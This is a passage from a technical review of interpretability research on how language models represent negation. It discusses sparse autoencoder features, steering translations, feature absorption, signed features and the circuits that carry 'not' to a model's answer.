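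Llama's feature is active mostly on tokens after the negation. In English, it was active at the full stop in 83 negated sentences and at "the" in 19. In French, it was active at "pas" in 69 sentences, which fits the pattern because "pas" follows "ne", where the negation begins. In Vietnamese, it was rarely active, which may be why steering worked least well there.

The Qwen feature combines the two patterns. In English, it was active at "not" in 132 sentences and at the full stop in 107. None of the tokens that Nguyen and colleagues list for it activated it in an affirmative sentence.

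A feature that recognises a word in the source can also add its equivalent to the translation. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that mainly analyse the input from those that mainly affect the output, but the two roles are closely linked in translation, since the output has to express the meaning of the input in another language. If the residual stream records that the source contains a negation, later layers will write one. Steering with Gemma's feature may therefore work much like typing "not" into the source sentence. That would explain why the feature transfers so well between languages, without requiring it to carry out any logic.

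The averaged direction isn't tied to the English word "not". Six models translated 44 negated Chinese sentences with an English antonym or a negative prefix, as in "We are unwilling to participate in the discussion". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68.2% of these cases, here to "We want to participate in the discussion". But the Chinese sentences were built to contain the negation marker "不", so the direction may still represent that marker rather than negation in general. Nguyen and colleagues ran this check with the averaged direction, not with the sparse features.

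### How far languages share their negation features

An earlier study, *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025), had less clear-cut results. The researchers trained dictionaries on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and of Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model. They also trained classifiers to detect grammatical properties, such as tense and number, from the models' activations in 23 languages. For each property and language, they picked the 32 features that most influenced the classifier, then measured how much these lists overlapped between languages.

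The overlap reached 50% for some properties. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The two models mostly agreed on which properties had a high overlap, but not on negative polarity. Nguyen and colleagues describe negation as weakly shared across languages.

One feature could work in every language even if the overlap between languages is weak. Brinkmann and colleagues defined overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two lists. If English and Vietnamese shared only one influential feature, the overlap would be 1 in 63, or 1.6%, even if that feature alone could flip a translation. The other 31 features in each list might respond to how that language forms its negations.

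The studies also differed in layer and model. Brinkmann and colleagues worked with layer 16, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found effective sparse features only in layers 4 and 13 of a slightly newer Llama. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features had a large effect on the classifier but not a similar effect on what the model wrote. They steered only tense, gender and number, so they did not test whether any of their negation features could change a translation.

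The averaged directions from Nguyen and colleagues suggest partial sharing between languages. The cosine similarity between two languages' directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated, ranged from 0.48 to 0.82. This is consistent with a common component, which would explain the transfer, and a substantial component specific to each language.

### What a label can't tell

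Researchers have steered with only a tiny fraction of the features in published dictionaries. Most of the others have only an automatic label and a few statistics. For example, Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, lists feature 2986 in layer 7 of OpenAI's GPT-2 Small. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much newer and larger OpenAI model, labeled it "phrases indicating negation or contradiction".

This feature promotes the token "necessarily" most, followed by "exactly". Both often come after "not". It also promotes "withstanding" and "eworthy", though less strongly. These complete "notwithstanding" and "noteworthy" when they follow the letters "not". The "not" in "noteworthy" isn't a negation, so the feature may be helping GPT-2 predict what comes after those three letters.

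Feature 1211 in the same dictionary has the same label on Neuronpedia, but it promotes words like "advisable", "easy" and "feasible", which can complete a phrase such as "it is not". The label is too broad to distinguish the two features, and *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* points out that automatic explanations tend to have this problem.

GPT-2 Small also shows that a model can have features with this label and still fail at negation. Tariq, Cong and colleagues report in *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 workshop paper, that GPT-2 Small scored close to chance on artificial logic tasks. Its answers depended on which words were present, not on how they fitted together.

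They then tested the much larger Gemma-2-27B, replacing ordinary words with invented ones. This ruled out the easiest shortcut, because a model can't have memorised the opposite of a word it has never seen. In layer 10, they found a small set of features that were active for "no", "never", "fail" and "un-". Intervening on these features could invert what they call the model's logical state. Ablating features in early layers weakened the later representations by about 40%.

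Tariq and colleagues conclude that the features act as general operators rather than detectors of particular words. The features respond to a variety of negative expressions, which is evidence against a detector for "not" alone. But a feature could respond to many negative expressions without operating on anything, and "fail" and "un-" often share an unpleasant tone as well as a negative meaning. To count as operators, the features would also have to behave correctly in sentences whose tone or wording doesn't match their logic.

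### Detector, scope marker, sentiment or operator

At least four kinds of feature could be more active on "He is not happy with the price" than on "He is happy with the price". A word detector is active on a particular word, here "not". A scope marker is active on the content that a negation applies to. A negative-sentiment feature tracks unpleasantness or disapproval. An operator changes the model's representation of P into one that the model treats as ¬P.

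Sentences about happy customers can't tell these apart, but other sentences can. The table shows how an ideal example of each kind would behave.

| Sentence | Detector for "not" | Scope marker | Negative sentiment | Result of a correct operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup is not bad | on | on at "bad" | on at "bad", off for the whole | the soup isn't bad |
| The soup is not only hot but also salty | on | off at "hot" | off | the soup is hot and salty |
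| The cook is unhappy | off | on at "happy", if it is a separate token | on | the cook isn't happy |
| The fire failed to spread | off | on at "spread" | on at "failed", off for the whole | the fire didn't spread |
| It is not true that the soup is not hot | on twice | on at "hot" | off | the soup is hot |

"Not bad" helps distinguish features for negation from features for negative opinion, because it is a negation but usually mild praise. It works best alongside "good", "bad" and "not good". A negation feature should be active on "not good" and "not bad", while a feature for a negative overall opinion should be active on "bad" and "not good".

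It is worth checking whether Gemma's negation feature responds to negative sentiment, because the feature is in layer 4, an early layer. *Negative Before Positive* found that language models process good and bad news at different depths, with bad news depending on early layers. Still, sentiment doesn't explain well what Nguyen and colleagues observed, since making a model's output gloomier shouldn't turn "Schneider testified" into "Schneider did not testify".

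In "The soup is not only hot but also salty", the word "not" applies to "only", and the sentence implies that the soup is hot. A feature that detects the word "not" would activate here, but a feature that marks content as denied should stay off at "hot". In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) gave models worked examples and asked them to identify the negation and its scope. The models could do this only to some extent, and their difficulty with scope varied with the format of the answer.

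Llama's feature is active on the words after a negation, as a scope marker would be, but it is also active on the full stop, so it may only indicate that a "not" occurred earlier in the sentence. A sentence such as "He is not happy with the price but he paid" could test this. The feature should be off by "paid" if it marks scope, and still on if it only indicates an earlier "not".

Tariq and colleagues find features that are active for both "un-" and "no". This is evidence of a broad notion of negation, but not specifically of logical negation. "Unhappy" is a contrary of "happy", so it means more than "not happy", which also covers people who are neither. A feature that is active on "unhappy" could also be responding to sadness rather than to the prefix. Words like "unharmed" and "unbroken" are better tests because they have the prefix but a pleasant meaning.

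"The fire failed to spread" means that the fire didn't spread, although it doesn't contain the word "not". "The bank failed" uses the same verb but has no second verb to negate. A feature that is equally active on "failed" in both sentences probably tracks failure. A feature that is active on "spread" in the first sentence, but less active there in "The fire managed to spread", is a better candidate for negation.

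Double negation shows most clearly why a feature's activity alone can't identify it as a logical operator. The test is whether the model uses its representation of "It is not true that the soup is not hot" in the same way as its representation of "The soup is hot".

Counting the positions where a feature is active isn't enough to determine whether a sentence is negated. French expresses a single negation with two words around the verb, and the Gemma and Qwen features are active on both. If later layers classified a sentence as affirmative whenever the number of active positions was even, they would misclassify ordinary French negations. The model must have some other way to identify which words belong to the same negation.

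Some evidence suggests that models register more than the presence of a negation word. *NegNLI-BR* (2026), a Portuguese benchmark for drawing inferences from negated sentences, measures how much a negation changes a model's internal representations. Negations that were important for the inference had a stable effect, distinct from the effects of unimportant negations and neutral filler words. If models only detected the word, the two kinds of negation should have had similar effects. But the measurement covers whole representations, so it doesn't show whether any single sparse feature distinguishes the two.

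### The translation result against the four tests

Nguyen and colleagues' features generalize well. They flipped sentences with new predicates, including some with no familiar opposite, such as testifying by video, and they worked in eight languages. However, all the negations were explicit and attached to verbs, so the features remain untested on prefixes like "un-" and verbs like "fail".

The experiments hardly test binding. Each short sentence has a single clause, and Nguyen and colleagues intervened on all of its tokens at once, so there was only one thing to negate. In the longer sentences, they intervened only on the tokens of the main clause, so they chose what the negation should apply to. The success of this method suggests that a negation may attach to particular content partly by being at the same token positions. A harder test would use two predicates and try to turn "The soup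 is hot and salty" into "The soup is hot and not salty" by intervening only on "salty".

They never ran the reversal test, because they didn't ask the steered models to draw conclusions. In the kumquat example, the test would give a model the sentence "He has eaten fruit" and ask whether he has eaten kumquats. Without steering, the right answer is "we can't tell". Adding the negation direction to the sentence should change it to "no". If the sentence is "He has eaten kumquats" and the question is about fruit, the answer should change from "yes" to "we can't tell". A feature that only swapped "yes" and "no" would fail this second case. The inversion that Tariq and colleagues report is closer to this test than a translation is, but inverting an answer isn't enough to pass it either.

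The experiments didn't pose iteration either. Nguyen and colleagues added the direction only to affirmative sentences and subtracted it only from negated ones. Logical negation does not need to be told which way to go, and applying it twice brings back the original statement. Adding a fixed vector can't do that by itself. If we add $\alpha d$ twice, we get

$$(h + \alpha d) + \alpha d = h + 2\alpha d,$$

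which equals $h$ only if the push was zero to begin with. The later layers would have to treat a double push as though it were none. It seems more likely that adding the direction to "The soup is not hot" would leave the translation negated, or garble it. In that case the feature would be more like a switch with one setting for "negated" and another for "affirmative" than like the operator ¬, and translating simple sentences would not reveal the difference.

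## What a sparse dictionary can miss or misreport about negation

The negation features in the previous section came from trained dictionaries, and training affects which features a dictionary contains and when they are active. A model could represent negation well even if its dictionary has no clean negation feature. A feature that appears to represent negation could also detect little more than the word "not".

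### Activations that cannot go below zero

Suppose a model stores polarity along one direction $p$, with affirmative clauses at $+p$ and negated clauses at $-p$. A standard autoencoder's activations are never negative, so it needs two features to cover both, one with decoder direction $p$ and another with $-p$. Someone browsing the dictionary might find only one of them. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, searched for the features with the highest $\delta_f$, so a partner feature for affirmative clauses would have been at the bottom of their ranking.

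Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, let activations keep their sign. If $u$ is the encoder's output before any entries become zero, their autoencoder keeps the $k$ entries that are largest in absolute value:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } |u_i| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

One signed feature is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. Across four language models, dictionaries of signed features are reported to have lower reconstruction error than Top-K and JumpReLU dictionaries at most levels of sparsity. When two of the models were steered towards safer behaviour, they scored 0.4 to 3.1 points higher on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with signed features than with Top-K features. They also lost less general knowledge, scoring 0.7 to 2.5 points higher on MMLU.

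These gains are modest, and the improvement in reconstruction may depend on how the autoencoder is trained. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) compared the two designs in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the signed version had a slightly higher error (0.177 against 0.166). It did much better on artificial data, reducing the error from 0.447 to 0.318 in one case. But they had generated that data from signed features, so the result shows only that signed activations help when the underlying features are signed.

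In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) gave each feature two thresholds. The feature is positive above the upper threshold, negative below the lower one and zero in between. They compared dictionaries of 16,384 signed features with ordinary ones twice that size, at three sites in each of two models. With about 64 features active per token, the signed dictionaries explained between 0.8 percentage points less and 2.2 points more of the variance. Their share of dead features (features that are never active) was 35 to 82 percentage points lower. Against ordinary dictionaries of the same size, the advantage was smaller, and at one of the six sites it reversed.

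These signed features rarely have "P" on one side and "not P" on the other. Wieciech and colleagues had two language models compare texts from the positive and negative sides of 150 features, without knowing which were which. The judges agreed on a verdict for 135 features and found a clear opposition in two of them. They considered the two sides unrelated 64% of the time, about as often as for randomly paired texts. The audit may have missed some real oppositions, because both judges could make at least partial sense of both sides for only 36% of the features. But clear opposition was also rare in AbsTopK features and in pairs of ordinary features with nearly opposite directions.

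Wieciech and colleagues point out that the training objective rewards economy, not meaningful opposites, so one feature can combine any two things that are anticorrelated in the data. A negative activation on a heat feature could therefore stand for cold, a denial of heat, or something unrelated to temperature.

Researchers can steer a model with signed features in both directions. Increasing a feature and decreasing it had nearly opposite effects on the model's next-token predictions, with an average correlation of −0.83. This is less of an advantage over ordinary dictionaries than it seems, because an experimenter can always subtract an ordinary feature's decoder direction, as Nguyen and colleagues did to remove negations from translations.

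### How a narrower feature can absorb negation

A larger dictionary often splits a smaller dictionary's feature into several, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a feature for mathematics may become separate features for algebra and geometry. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with an uppercase "L" (*A is for Absorption*, 2024). Splitting does little harm as long as one finds all the resulting features. Separate features for "not", "never" and "no longer" could together cover most English negations.

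Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a feature that looks general is inactive in certain cases because a narrower feature has taken over its contribution.

The sparsity penalty encourages feature absorption. Suppose a model adds a unit vector $n$ to its activations at every negation. At "no longer", it also adds a perpendicular unit vector $l$ for whatever is specific to that phrase. The activation is then $n$ at "not" and $n + l$ at "no longer". The obvious dictionary has two features, with decoder directions $n$ and $l$. In the absorbed version, the second feature has direction $n + l$ instead. Both versions reconstruct both activations perfectly, so they differ only in the sparsity penalty $\lambda \sum_i f_i \|d_i\|_2$, which is lower for the absorbed version.

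| Dictionary | Active at "not" | Charge | Active at "no longer" | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features, $n$ and $l$ | $n$ | $\lambda$ | $n$ and $l$ | $2\lambda$ |
| Absorbed, $n$ and $n+l$ | $n$ | $\lambda$ | $n+l$ | $1.41\lambda$ |

The absorbed version saves $0.59\lambda$ every time "no longer" occurs and costs nothing extra at "not". (A Top-K autoencoder has a similar incentive, because the absorbed version uses one of its K places instead of two.) The encoder can easily turn the general feature off at the right moment by computing

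$$f_{general} = \mathrm{ReLU}(n \cdot x - l \cdot x), \qquad f_{no\,longer} = \mathrm{ReLU}(l \cdot x).$$

The first feature's value is 1 at "not" and 0 at "no longer", and the second feature's values are the reverse. A person who read the first feature's strongest examples would label it "negation" and have no reason to suspect that it misses "no longer". The model represents negation in both cases, since $n$ is present in both activations.

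Chanin and colleagues produced the same pattern in a simulation with four known directions. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but it learned the absorbed version when one occurred only with another.

They also found absorption in real models. A dictionary for Gemma-2-2B had a feature that seemed to detect words starting with "s", but on "short" it was inactive and a feature for that specific word was active instead. Ablating the "short" feature affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other feature did. The effect disappeared when they first removed the part of the feature's direction that pointed along "starts with S". That part would be easy to overlook because the cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.12, but the "short" feature was so strongly active that it contributed about as much of the "starts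 with S" direction as the general feature normally would.

Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. The tests measured spelling features, so we don't know how often negation features have such gaps. But the conditions for absorption are present, since every "no longer" is also a negation.

Absorption could also make an ablation experiment misleading. After the general feature was ablated, the model would still treat sentences with "no longer" as negated, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it handles them by a separate mechanism. Steering would not reveal the problem, because the general feature still has the decoder direction $n$. The features that Nguyen and colleagues found could therefore flip translations reliably while being inactive on many negated sentences. Absorption is one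 possible reason why their Llama feature was rarely active in Vietnamese.

### The same vector in different dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that dictionaries of different sizes yield different units, which suggests that they don't find the basic units of a model's representations. By combining features from dictionaries of different sizes, they showed that the dictionaries are incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a first one. Features from the larger dictionary often broke down into combinations of features from a smaller one, much as the absorbed feature $n + l$ would break down into $n$ and $l$.

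This creates a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether a model represents "not hot" as a unit. Let $h$ be a unit vector for heat, perpendicular to $n$, and suppose the activation at "not hot" is $n + h$. A dictionary that has features for $n$, for $h$ and for $n + h$ can rebuild this activation in two ways:

$$1 \cdot n + 1 \cdot h = 1 \cdot (n + h).$$

Suppose a model represents "not hot" by adding two perpendicular unit vectors, one for negation and one for "hot". A sparse autoencoder with unit-length decoder vectors and an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$ can reconstruct the sum with two features, for a penalty of $2\lambda$, or with a single "not hot" feature, for a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. The sparsity penalty therefore favors the single feature, even though the model has simply added two separate parts. Whether the autoencoder learns that feature depends partly on how common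 the phrase is in the training text and how many features the autoencoder has to spare. A large dictionary might contain many features for particular negated concepts for this reason, so finding them doesn't show that the model needs one for each.

Training the same autoencoder twice can also give different results. Nelson and colleagues trained Top-K autoencoders on Pythia-160M from different random starting points and matched up the most similar features. Of the features that were active on an input in either of two runs, only about 40% were active in both. They proved that two encoders can share a dictionary and reconstruct the activations equally well but activate different features.

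"Layer 4, feature 331" identifies an entry in one dictionary for Gemma-3-4B, and another dictionary for the same layer might have no close equivalent. Nguyen and colleagues found polarity-flipping features in three separate dictionaries, so their result is probably not an accident of one training run. It doesn't show how many features polarity flipping would be split across in a dictionary of a million. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. To support a claim about how the model represents negation, researchers would need to repeat the search across several sizes and training runs.

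### Features that follow cue words

Researchers often look for a feature by comparing texts that have some property with texts that lack it, but the two groups usually differ in other ways. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined this problem for features that supposedly represent reasoning. Written reasoning tends to contain words like "wait" and "therefore", so a feature that detects those words will also separate reasoning from other text.

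In one study, researchers tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each, they picked the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary text and identified the words that activated each feature most strongly. They then inserted a few of these words into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, whereas a feature that represents reasoning should have changed little.

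These figures include small effects, and Ma and colleagues counted the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. In the combinations that used Gemma 3 or DeepSeek models, 23% to 66% of features showed a large effect, which is still a high proportion for features chosen because they seemed to represent reasoning.

Next, Ma and colleagues took 248 features that had passed the insertion test and had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples. For each feature, Gemini wrote texts that contained no reasoning but might activate the feature, and it paraphrased reasoning texts so that the feature might become inactive. It had up to ten attempts and could see how active the feature was on each text. Gemini judged that none of the 248 was a genuine reasoning feature. This standard was very demanding, because few features of any kind would pass ten rounds of targeted counterexamples.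 Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's reasoning could be spread over many features, which their test would not detect.

They offer a mathematical reason to expect sparse features to follow cue words. Write the activation for a piece of reasoning as

$$x = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction for a cue such as "wait" and $g$ is a random vector, about one unit long, spread evenly over many other directions. When the decoder directions are perpendicular unit vectors, the best sparse code reduces the size of every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets any coefficient smaller than that to zero. Let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, and spread $g$ over 100 directions. The cue's coefficient drops from 1 to 0.8. The other coefficients have a typical size of 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.2, so about 95% of them become zero. The two parts of the activation were equally strong, but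 almost all that remains is the cue.

The word "not" is a stable cue, but its consequences vary with the content. It rules out "Madrid" in one sentence and blocks the inference from "dog" to "mammal" in another. If the model spreads these consequences over many directions, an autoencoder may keep a feature for the word but lose most of the information about its consequences.

Nguyen and colleagues used sentence pairs that differ only in the negation marker, so their ranking cannot separate the marker from its meaning. Adding "not" to an affirmative sentence usually negates it, so an insertion test for negation needs sentences in which the word appears but doesn't deny the content that follows, such as "Whether or not the soup is hot, serve it" or "Why not try the soup?" It also needs paraphrases that deny something without the word, such as "The soup is anything but hot".

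Steering doesn't prove that a feature represents negation either. Ma and colleagues point out that amplifying a feature for "wait" can make a model write "wait" more often without making it reconsider anything. When they amplified each of three supposed reasoning features, accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Steering that reverses the meaning of a translation is stronger evidence, but a feature that only prompts the model to write "not" could also reverse it.

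### Features that miss similar sentences

The texts people read to label a feature can't show where the feature is inactive but should be active. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common these omissions are. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and had the model write 10 similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

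A study of 2,061 features from a million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B found that most had high sensitivity, meaning they usually activated on new texts similar to their original examples. But of the 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on at most half of the similar texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Flaws in the new texts probably don't explain these failures. Human judges rated 79% of a sample of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate one.

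A feature labelled "negation" could activate on "The door was not locked" but not on "The gate was not locked". Absorption is one possible cause, and Tian and colleagues describe it as a special case of low sensitivity. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, so choosing a larger one to get more specific features may also cause more of these omissions.

The study's results may apply less well to negation than to simpler features. Tian and colleagues excluded any feature that was often inactive when they shortened its examples to about ten tokens on either side. This filter makes the measurement more reliable, but it could remove features that track a negation over a long sentence, which are the ones most relevant to scope.

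### Simple alternatives to a dictionary

To test whether a model represents negation, researchers could use a linear probe instead of a sparse dictionary. A linear probe is a simple classifier, which they would train on the model's activations for clauses labelled as negated or affirmative.

Chanin and colleagues compared probes with dictionary features at detecting a word's first letter. For each letter, they trained a probe and picked the dictionary feature that most resembled it. Averaged over the letters, none of the Gemma dictionaries they tested performed as well as the probes. Dictionaries with few active features tended to miss words that started with the letter, while those with many tended to include words that didn't.

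The comparison favours the probe because it learns from labels and can use the whole activation vector. A dictionary feature has to help reconstruct activations from all kinds of text. Combining several features can recover some of the lost accuracy. For example, adding a second feature for the letter "L" helped considerably because the dictionary had separate features for uppercase and lowercase. Still, a probe is the more direct way to test only whether a model's activations contain information about negation. It can respond to cue words alone just as easily as a feature can, so it needs the same control sentences.

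The usual alternative for steering is a difference in means, an averaged direction of the kind Nguyen and colleagues also used. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which this simple method outperformed sparse features, but their own signed features did about as well as the averaged direction. The signed features scored higher on HarmBench in one of four comparisons and slightly lower in the other three, while preserving as much general knowledge or a little more. Single features also roughly matched the averaged direction in the translation experiments.

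Sparse features can therefore compete with simple methods at changing a model's output, even though they are less reliable at detecting a property. This is because steering uses only a feature's decoder direction, while detection depends on its encoder. In the absorption example, the general feature has exactly the right direction for steering but fails to detect "no longer".

Nguyen and colleagues found their features with the same labelled pairs that gave them the averaged direction. The dictionary therefore did not reduce the labelling they needed for flipping translations, although dictionaries are supposed to remove the need to specify a concept in advance. Its possible benefit was a more specific direction, whose activity they could inspect word by word.

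### What to infer from a missing or found feature

If a search finds no negation feature, the model may still represent negation. The information could be split among narrower features, spread over many weak ones, or lost in reconstruction.

Training one probe for negation on the original activations $x$ and another on the reconstructions $\hat{x}$ could help distinguish these cases. If only the first succeeds, the autoencoder has probably lost the information. If both succeed, the information is in the dictionary's features, but no single feature isolates it. If both fail, it is more plausible that the model doesn't represent negation at that layer, though it might do so in a way a linear probe can't detect.

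Finding a negation feature shows that one direction in the dictionary is associated with negation on the sentences tested. Successful steering shows that the direction can also change the model's output. The feature may still be inactive for some negations, and the model may have other ways to represent negation.

A sparse dictionary's limits matter most when researchers ask whether a model has one general "not" or a separate representation for each negated concept. A general negation feature could miss cases that the model's own representation covers, and a single feature for "not hot" could stand for separate "not" and "hot" representations that the model added together. To find out which the model uses, researchers have to trace how it combines "not" and "hot".

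## How a model gets from "not Y" to an answer

Given the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model could arrive at "dog" by raising the scores of animals in general and then lowering those of amphibians such as frogs and newts. Or it could build a vector for "not an amphibian" that itself raises the scores of mammals, birds and fish. Zhejian Zhou, Tianyi Zhou and colleagues call these routes suppression and construction in *How Language Models Process Negation*.

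Construction needs a negated representation, an internal vector that stands for the whole phrase "not Y", and information about the alternatives as well as about Y. Suppression needs only what the model has already learned about Y, so it could work for any Y, including one with no opposite. Earlier studies of language models had found attention heads that lower the scores of the tokens they attend to, which gave some reason to expect suppression. Zhou and colleagues cite neuroscience research that points towards construction in people.

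Simply adding a vector for "not" to a vector for Y can't produce the answer. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" can each raise the score of "Italy" independently. "Not" doesn't favour any answer by itself. Suppose the vector at "gas" in "not a gas" is $g + n$, where $n$ stands for "not", and a token's score is the product of this vector with a fixed direction $w$. Then

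$$w \cdot (g + n) = w \cdot g + w \cdot n.$$

The term $w \cdot n$ doesn't depend on Y, so "not" would raise the score of "solid" just as much in "not in Asia" as in "not a gas". Some later step has to process $n$ and $g$ together. This could happen in the attention heads or the MLPs. An MLP is a small network within each layer that transforms the vector at each token position separately, and its units are called neurons.

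### Models that react to "not" and still answer wrongly

Zhou and colleagues wrote 81 questions by hand and had GPT-4 expand the set to 162. They put each question into four templates, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. The affirmative prompt in each pair has "indeed" where the negated prompt has "not". Each pair has one answer that fits the affirmative prompt (such as "frog") and one that fits the negated prompt (such as "dog"). The researchers tested six open models with about 7 billion parameters each, all without instruction training.

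Researchers compared the logits of two answers, "dog" and "frog", where "dog" is correct for the negated prompt. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog", with $\Delta_{not}$ measured on the prompt containing "not" and $\Delta_{indeed}$ on the same prompt with "indeed" instead. The model is accurate on the negated prompt if $\Delta_{not} > 0$, and it is sensitive to the negation if $\Delta_{not} > \Delta_{indeed}$. If "frog" leads by 6 points after "indeed" and by 1 point after "not", the model is sensitive to the negation but not accurate.

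The models were accurate on 92–97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones. Their sensitivity was 95–98%, meaning that "not" nearly always moved the scores in the right direction, but about half the time it didn't move them far enough.

Sensitivity is weak evidence that a model processes negation, because any shift counts, however small. If "not" only made a model less certain of everything, the lead of "frog" would shrink and the model would count as sensitive. Zhou and colleagues checked that randomly chosen answer tokens don't produce an equally large average shift. That rules out chance but not a general loss of certainty, which would shrink a large lead like that of "frog" and have no consistent effect on random pairs. Following the negation through the layers gives better evidence that models process it.

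### How "not" reaches the last token

The model predicts its answer at the last token of the prompt, so information about "not" has to reach that token. It mostly gets there through the words that "not" applies to.

Zhou and colleagues took the activations on the last token of Y, such as "amphibian", in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and reduced them to two dimensions. They then fitted a line to separate negated prompts from affirmative ones and tested it on held-out prompts. By layer 4, the line separated them almost perfectly, so attention has brought information about "not" to the position of Y. This test doesn't show that the model has combined "not" with Y, because the activation could just be the sum of a vector for each, which Zhou and colleagues consider plausible.

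Yoon and colleagues traced the route in questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" They ran each question with and without the negation and swapped parts of the attention output between the two runs. The effect of a swap is how far it moves the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities towards its value in the other run, with 100% for a complete change. In Gemma 3-12B, these were the largest effects along three paths:

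| From | To | Layers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | "the capital of" | 8–11 | 15.1% |
| "the capital of" | last token | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| "not" | last token | any | 1.3% |

The direct path carries almost nothing. *How Language Models Compute Negation*, a 2026 workshop study of Gemma-3 and Qwen3 models, reports a similar route, in which negation first enters the information about the relation (here, being the capital of something) and then spreads to the final position in middle-to-late layers. This is evidence against the idea that a model works out "Madrid" as usual and negates it only at the end.

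To find the layers that matter for the second half of the route, Zhou and colleagues let the last token attend only to itself and the first token, a start marker with no content. Attention heads already direct 64–80% of their attention to these two positions on average, so the restriction blocks information from elsewhere without disturbing the model too much. In Llama-3.1-8B, applying this restriction in a few layers around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts. Yoon and colleagues tested the instruction-trained version of this model on different questions. When they subtracted the average effect of negation from the last token, the answer scores changed most at layer 13.

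In the much smaller GPT-2 Small, the relevant heads also seem to be in the middle. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, swapped activations between affirmative and negated sentences and found the strongest effects in layers 4 to 6, especially in two heads. They scored each pair by

$$\log P(t \mid \text{affirmative}) - \log P(t \mid \text{negated}),$$

where $t$ is the same target word in both cases, and treated a positive score as a failure. This is hard to interpret. If $t$ is "Paris" and the sentences are about the capital of France, a model that understands "not" should make "Paris" less likely after it, which gives a positive score. The study may therefore have located heads that affect negation without establishing whether they help or hinder it. On an outside dataset, switching off the heads changed the average score only from 0.762 to 0.755,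 in the opposite direction from the main experiment.

### What the last token receives

If the information that reaches the middle layers already represents "solid" when the prompt contains "not a gas", that would support construction. If it represents only that the question is negated, later layers must still find an alternative.

To look for alternatives, Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the attention outputs at the last token in layers 10 to 18. They gave the ten most promoted tokens from each layer to another language model, gpt-oss-120b, which judged whether any were related to "not Y". It found a related token in at least one layer in more than 80% of examples. They then repeated the test with the tokens whose scores the attention outputs lowered most, this time looking for tokens related to Y. When Y was "Europe", for instance, the outputs lowered the scores of "Europeans"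 and "europe". The judge found such tokens in just over 30% of examples. Both kinds of evidence peaked at layer 14, which Zhou and colleagues had also identified in the blocking experiments. They conclude that models use both routes but rely more on construction.

The 80% figure is probably too high. The judge could look for a match among about 90 tokens per example, and its instructions allowed loose matches. Their worked example for "not biodegradable" accepts "remaining", because something that doesn't decompose remains, and "commercial", because commercial things may be unnatural. Running the same procedure on the affirmative prompts would show how often such matches occur without negation.

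The 30% figure probably understates suppression. An attention output could lower the score of "Europe" considerably without putting it among the ten lowest tokens in a vocabulary of over 100,000. More importantly, a model can suppress an answer by no longer promoting it. If an attention head normally adds 5 points to the score of "frog" but adds nothing after "not", one can detect the suppression only by comparing the head's outputs on the prompts with and without "not".

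Yoon and colleagues subtracted the last-token activation for each original question from the last-token activation for its negated version. In Gemma 3-12B, these differences pointed in much the same direction whatever the question was about. Their average cosine similarity to the mean difference reached 0.853 at layer 22. Subtracting the mean difference from the activation on negated questions brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. This direction, which Yoon and colleagues call the negation signal, is the same for questions about Spain and France, so it can't specify which city to name.

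This seems to conflict with finding "solid" in the attention outputs, but both could be true. A difference with a cosine of 0.853 to the mean has about 73% of its squared length along the shared direction ($0.853^2 \approx 0.73$), and the remaining 27% could carry information about particular alternatives. The shared part may also matter less than its length suggests. In the smaller Gemma-3-4B, Nguyen and colleagues found that a single dimension with almost no effect on polarity accounted for most of the length of their averaged direction. If Gemma 3-12B has a similar dimension, the cosine would overstate how similar the differences are in the dimensions that affect the model's behavior.

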